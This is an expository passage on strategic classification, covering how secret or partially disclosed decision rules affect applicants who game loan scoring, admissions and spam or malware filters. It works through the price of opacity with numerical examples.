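The fixed secrets in the Gmail study delayed the attacker but did not stop him, because he could guess at them and average over his guesses. Models with different seeds are similar, so a change that fools many substitutes usually fools the real model too. In the earlier formula, $V$ therefore stays close to 1 even though the attacker never learns the secret. The byte positions were also secret, but a substitute that reads almost the right part of a file closely approximates the real model, and the attacker can use test files to find out which guesses are close.

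The key held up against the same attack because a wrong guess at it gives the attacker much less information about the right one. An AES key has at least 128 bits, so there are more than $10^{38}$ possible keys, and substitutes trained with 512 of them respond differently to the same change. A change that fools all 512 mostly exploits what the models have in common regardless of the key, which is apparently not much. The comparison is slightly uneven, since the attacker had up to 4,096 substitutes against the hidden positions, and using more than 512 against the key might have raised his 20%.

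If a classifier makes a fresh random draw for each query, earlier queries can't reveal the next draw, but an attacker can resend the same input until a draw lets it through. Resending doesn't help against a secret key, which gives every copy of an input the same answer, but the attacker can use those answers to improve his next attempt. Neither defence is enough for a service that answers unlimited free queries, so both work better when the provider also limits queries or closes the accounts of people who keep sending forbidden files.

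## When secrecy raises the classifier's own error

Designers use keys and random draws to stop attackers from finding an input that gets through. That makes sense when nobody who alters an input deserves to get through. But when a bank scores loan applications, many of the people who adjust their applications would repay, and the bank wants to approve them. If the bank hides its rule, some of them will adjust the wrong thing and the bank will turn them away.

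### Applicants who change their features

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its standard form. One of its examples is the number of books in a family's home, which correlates strongly with how well the children do at school. If a college used this number in admissions, parents could raise it by buying books that no one reads.

Their model is a Stackelberg game in which the designer publishes a rule $f$ that gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Someone with features $x$ then changes them to

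$$\Delta_f(x)=\arg\max_{u}\ \big[f(u)-c(x,u)\big]$$

where $c(x,u)$ is the cost of the change. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so nobody pays 2 or more to get it. The designer wants the decision to match $h(x)$, the label the person deserved before changing anything. The books don't make the child a better student, and an extra credit card doesn't make a borrower more likely to repay.

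Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change is the price of the new state minus the value of the old one, as with buying books. For arbitrary costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard. They set aside earlier games between classifier and attacker, including Dalvi and colleagues', which they call zero-sum, because a good student's admission to a good college benefits both sides. Dalvi and colleagues' game isn't zero-sum, since the spammer's costs are no gain to the designer, but the objection still applies because no spam message in that game should be delivered.

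Companies often keep their scoring rules secret to prevent this kind of gaming. Hardt and colleagues reply that a rule may leak and that outsiders can often work it out from its decisions. In Germany, for example, volunteers donated their records to a project that tried to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit agency SCHUFA.

### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens when a company does both things at once. It trains a rule $f$ that would work well if everyone knew it, and then keeps the rule secret. People look at decisions about others, such as their friends, and form a guess $\hat f$. They respond to the guess, but the company still judges them by $f$. The *price of opacity* is the resulting error minus the error when people respond to the true rule:

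$$\text{price}=\Pr\big[h(x)\neq f(\Delta_{\hat f}(x))\big]-\Pr\big[h(x)\neq f(\Delta_{f}(x))\big]$$

Suppose applicants' scores follow a standard normal distribution and the half with scores above 0 would repay. Anyone can raise their score by up to 2 without becoming more likely to repay. A bank that expects this sets the approval threshold at 2 and publishes it. Everyone originally above 0 who needs to raise their score does so, nobody originally below 0 can reach the threshold, and the bank makes no mistakes.

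Now suppose the bank keeps the bar secret and applicants guess that it is 1.9. Those between −0.1 and 1.9 raise their scores to 1.9 and fall short, while those between 1.9 and 2 think they have already passed and do nothing. The bank approves only the 2.3% of applicants whose original scores were above 2. It rejects all the other creditworthy applicants, who make up 47.7% of the population. Yet the guessed rule and the true rule disagree only about the 0.6% of people whose unaltered scores are between 1.9 and 2.

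A guess that is too high does much less harm. If applicants guess 2.1, most of them clear the real bar with a little to spare. Only those between 0 and 0.1 lose out, because they think the bar is beyond their reach.

| Bank's bar | Applicants' belief | Share on whom the two rules disagree | Creditworthy but rejected | Not creditworthy but approved | Price of opacity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
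| 2 | 2 (published) | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.6% | 47.7% | 0% | 47.7 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.5% | 4.0% | 0% | 4.0 |
| 1.9 | 1.9 (published) | 0% | 0% | 4.0% | – |
| 1.9 | 2 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | −4.0 |

A closer guess may not help. If everyone guesses 1.99, the two rules give different results for fewer than one person in 1,000, and the bank still rejects the same 47.7%. The example is harsh because applicants aim exactly at the bar they guessed. Applicants who knew their guess was uncertain would probably aim a little higher.

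### Who loses by the secret

Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose outcome depends on whether they respond to $f$ or to $\hat f$ the *enlargement set*:

$$E=\{x:\ f(\Delta_f(x))\neq f(\Delta_{\hat f}(x))\}$$

The enlargement set is so called because a small region of disagreement affects everyone who would move into it. In the second row of the table, the region from 1.9 to 2 produces an enlargement set from 0 to 2.

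The company would have accepted everyone in this set under a published rule, and it rejects them all under the secret one. The reason is that a person who knows the rule gets accepted whenever acceptance is affordable, so a wrong guess can only lose an acceptance. Secrecy therefore has two effects on the company's error. It adds the qualified people in the set, $E^+$, whom the company now wrongly rejects, and removes the unqualified ones, $E^-$, whom the published rule would have let in:

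$$\text{price}=\Pr[E^+]-\Pr[E^-]=\Pr[E]-2\Pr[E^-]$$

Everyone in $E^-$ is a mistake that the published rule would have made, so $\Pr[E^-]$ can't exceed that rule's error. This gives Ghalme and colleagues' main theorem. The price is positive whenever

$$\Pr[E]>2\Pr\big[h(x)\neq f(\Delta_f(x))\big]$$

The company can apply this test without knowing which members of $E$ are qualified. In the second and third rows of the table, the published rule makes no errors, so any enlargement set, however small, means that secrecy raises the error. More generally, the lower the error of a company's rule when published, the smaller the enlargement set needed for secrecy to raise it.

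The price of opacity can also be negative, as in the last row. There the bank has set its bar too low, so publishing it lets in the 4.0% of applicants between −0.1 and 0. If the bank hides the bar and people guess 2, those applicants give up and the errors disappear. The theorem's condition fails because the enlargement set is 4.0% of the population, less than twice the published rule's error, which is 8.0%. In Ghalme and colleagues' simulation of a population with two overlapping groups, the price stayed clearly negative even as people's guesses improved.

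The damage depends on the company's ignorance as well as the applicants'. If the bank knew that people always guess 0.1 too low, it could set the bar at 0. Applicants would then aim for −0.1, so nobody below 0 would pass, and everyone above 0 would pass without doing anything. Ghalme and colleagues prove that a designer who knows how people's guesses depend on the rule can learn a nearly optimal rule for those responses. A company that hides its rule usually doesn't know what people will guess, although it would know how they respond if it published the rule.

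### Simulated applicants and real loan records

Ghalme and colleagues measured the price of opacity on artificial data much like the example, using Hardt and colleagues' algorithm to train the company's rule. Each simulated person guessed the rule by training a classifier on a number of other people's scores and the decisions about them. With few observations, the price of opacity was about 0.5. It fell to about 0.3 at around 100 observations and then stopped falling, although people's guesses were already nearly right after about 30.

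The lack of further improvement fits the example, because a guess that is slightly too low does about as much damage as one that is much too low, and some guesses are still too low even with more data. In a follow-up with one feature, secrecy raised the error by about 0.35 in roughly half of the runs and not at all in the others.

The next experiment used 20,222 loan records from the lending website Prosper, with six features that a borrower could change, such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries. When simulated applicants knew the classification rule, its accuracy came close to the 84% of an ordinary linear classifier on unaltered applications. When they had to guess the rule, accuracy was about 9 points lower if they had seen few decisions. It was still about 4 points lower when each had seen 4,096, far more than anyone could gather from friends. With few observations,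 secrecy led to the rejection of roughly half of the creditworthy applicants, who would have been approved under a published rule.

These applicants' records were real, but a program generated their changes. The labels came from Prosper's own credit grades, so the experiment measured how well the rule agreed with another scoring system rather than whether people repaid. The sizes of these losses are therefore less informative than their persistence when applicants had plenty of data.

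Prosper also had a social network, so Ghalme and colleagues could simulate what particular members would learn from their friends and their friends' friends. A secret rule favours people who know many other applicants. One woman would have got her loan if she had left her application unchanged. Because all but one of her contacts had been refused, she misjudged the rule, changed her features and was refused too. Another could have qualified by making changes that were worth the effort, but had too few contacts to see this and didn't try.

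### Telling people part of the rule

A company can also publish some facts about its rule. A lender may say it ignores collateral, or an employer may say interviews will cover lists and binary trees. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models this as releasing a set of possible rules, which must include the real one. People start with beliefs about how likely each rule is, discard those outside the set, and make the change that maximizes their chance of acceptance minus the cost of the change.

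In one of their examples, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the qualified people are those above 1.9. Acceptance is worth 1, and raising a score by 1 costs 1. The company would ideally set the bar at 2.9, but scores stop at 2, so its best option is 2. If it publishes that bar, everyone above 1 raises their score to 2, and the company is right about only 55% of people.

Suppose instead that people think there is a 90% chance that the bar is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2, and that the company confirms only that it is one of the two. Someone who scores 1.5 finds it better to aim for 1.8 than for 2, and the company rejects them. Someone who already has 1.95 can remove the 10% risk of rejection by raising their score only 0.05, so they go to 2 and get in. Only people above 1.9 find this worthwhile, so the company makes no mistakes.

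This success depends on what people believe. If they thought the two bars equally likely, everyone above 1 would aim for 2 and accuracy would return to 55%. Secrecy also wastes the effort of the 45% of people with scores between 0.9 and 1.8, who all work to reach a bar that isn't the real one and fail.

Finding the best set to release is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs, even when each person has only a single score. Cohen and colleagues can find it efficiently when people consider every candidate rule equally likely. They also prove that if the bar is at least as high as the true standard, publishing it in full minimises the share of qualified people rejected. Releasing nothing never lets in more unqualified people than publishing the bar. A company should therefore publish its rule if it worries mainly about turning away good applicants, but may prefer some secrecy if it worries mainly about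 accepting bad ones.

People who are unsure which rule will be used may also play safe instead of weighing probabilities. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, assume that people change only if doing so would satisfy every rule in the published set. Suppose an employer announces that its interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms. Candidates who want to be certain of passing must prepare for both. Those who already have both skills need little preparation, but preparing for both will be too much work for many of the others.

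When the real rule is only a straight line through the data, decoy rules can deter unqualified people whom that line alone would let in. Hikri and Rosenfeld built an artificial data set that no single line separates. A classifier trained as if nobody would respond to it got 62.9% right once people did respond. One trained to expect fully informed responses got 88.4%. One decoy rule raised this to 94.5%, and two raised it to 99.2%. The data suited the method, but the comparison shows that partial disclosure can do better than training for full disclosure or ignoring people's responses.

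Using survey records from Alabama to predict who had a job, they limited how vague the published rule could be. Accuracy rose as they relaxed the limit, then levelled off because the training stopped using the extra vagueness. They compared this with a rule trained for full disclosure and made vague afterwards, which is close to what the company Ghalme and colleagues describe does. That rule's accuracy soon fell to 50%, no better than guessing on these data. Secrecy helped only when the designer planned for it during training.

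### Hiding the rule in repeated decisions

A college admits students every year and can change its rule between years. If it doesn't reveal the new rule, applicants can still look at the old ones, for instance from published cut-off scores. In Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, the person who arrives in round $t$ responds to a weighted average of the earlier rules $h_1,\dots,h_{t-1}$:

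$$\tilde h_t=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^{t-1}}\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-2}\gamma^{\tau}\,h_{t-1-\tau}$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how long people remember. At 0.5, each rule counts half as much as the one after it. Shao and colleagues find that, in this setting, hiding each rule instead of making it public can multiply the greatest number of mistakes a designer can be forced to make by about $1/(1-\gamma)$, or by $k_{\text{in}}$, the largest number of different starting points that can end up looking the same.

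The first factor comes from old rules that people still believe in. Suppose a bank used to approve people with several credit cards and now approves people with savings, and that creditworthy applicants can arrange either but not both. The applicants keep opening cards, and the bank keeps turning them away, until the new rule outweighs the old ones in their average. After a long history of the old rule, this takes 7 rounds if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 69 rounds if it is 0.99. If the bank had announced the change, the applicants would have switched to savings at once.

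The second factor arises because secrecy can hide people's true features from the designer. Under a public rule, a person who can't get accepted has no reason to change anything, so the designer sees their true features and can correct the rule if the rejection was a mistake. Under a secret rule, the same person may change their features in the mistaken hope of being accepted. The designer then sees only the altered features, which up to $k_{\text{in}}$ different people could have produced.

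Shao and colleagues prove that each factor is unavoidable in some situations. Their results assume that people arrive in the worst possible order, that the designer doesn't choose rules at random, and that a perfect rule exists. The designer can also start with a very lenient rule and tighten it after each unqualified person who gets in, which keeps the number of mistakes at most proportional to the number of candidate rules.

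Designers who choose a rule at random must also decide whether to reveal which rule they drew. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) compares the two policies by *regret*, the number of mistakes beyond those that the best fixed rule would have made. If people see only the odds, regret can grow in proportion to the number of decisions. If the designer draws a rule and reveals it before the next person responds, regret grows more slowly, so the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) improves the second result to within a constant factor of the best possible rate when nobody alters anything.

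### Spam and malware

Revealing the draw would ruin the coin-flipping spam filter, because the spammer would always use the trick it wasn't checking for. In Ahmadi and colleagues' model, the designer benefits from the draw even after revealing it, because before the draw an imagined opponent chooses who arrives next, and the person who arrives wants only to be accepted. They say transparency lets the designer and the people being judged cooperate against that opponent.

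In *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) distinguish applicants, who want a positive label, from adversaries, who want a wrong one. These aims coincide for an unqualified applicant, for whom a positive label would be wrong. A qualified applicant wants the correct label, as does the designer, and Hutton and colleagues observe that such a person's changes never harm the designer. In other cases, such as recommendations, everyone wants accurate predictions, and Levanon and Rosenfeld conclude that a company should then explain its model clearly.

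In Dalvi and colleagues' game, only spammers alter their messages, so the qualified part of the enlargement set, $E^+$, is empty and the price of opacity can't be above zero. For the adversary-aware toy filter, the price is −0.36, because its average error is 0.145 when the spammer mistakes it for the plain filter and 0.505 when he knows the rule. For the committed filter, which flags every message with "free", the same mistake doesn't change the error, so the price is zero.

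Hiding a malware detector's rule can therefore fail to help, as when attackers discover it through queries, but attackers' wrong guesses about the rule don't add to the detector's errors. This holds only if developers of harmless programs don't change them to get past the detector. A shop whose newsletters keep landing in the spam folder has a reason to rewrite them, and if it guesses the filter's rule wrongly, the filter keeps blocking mail that its customers asked for. The more such senders there are, the more the filter's designer has to gain from telling them part of the rule, provided that spammers can't use the same information.
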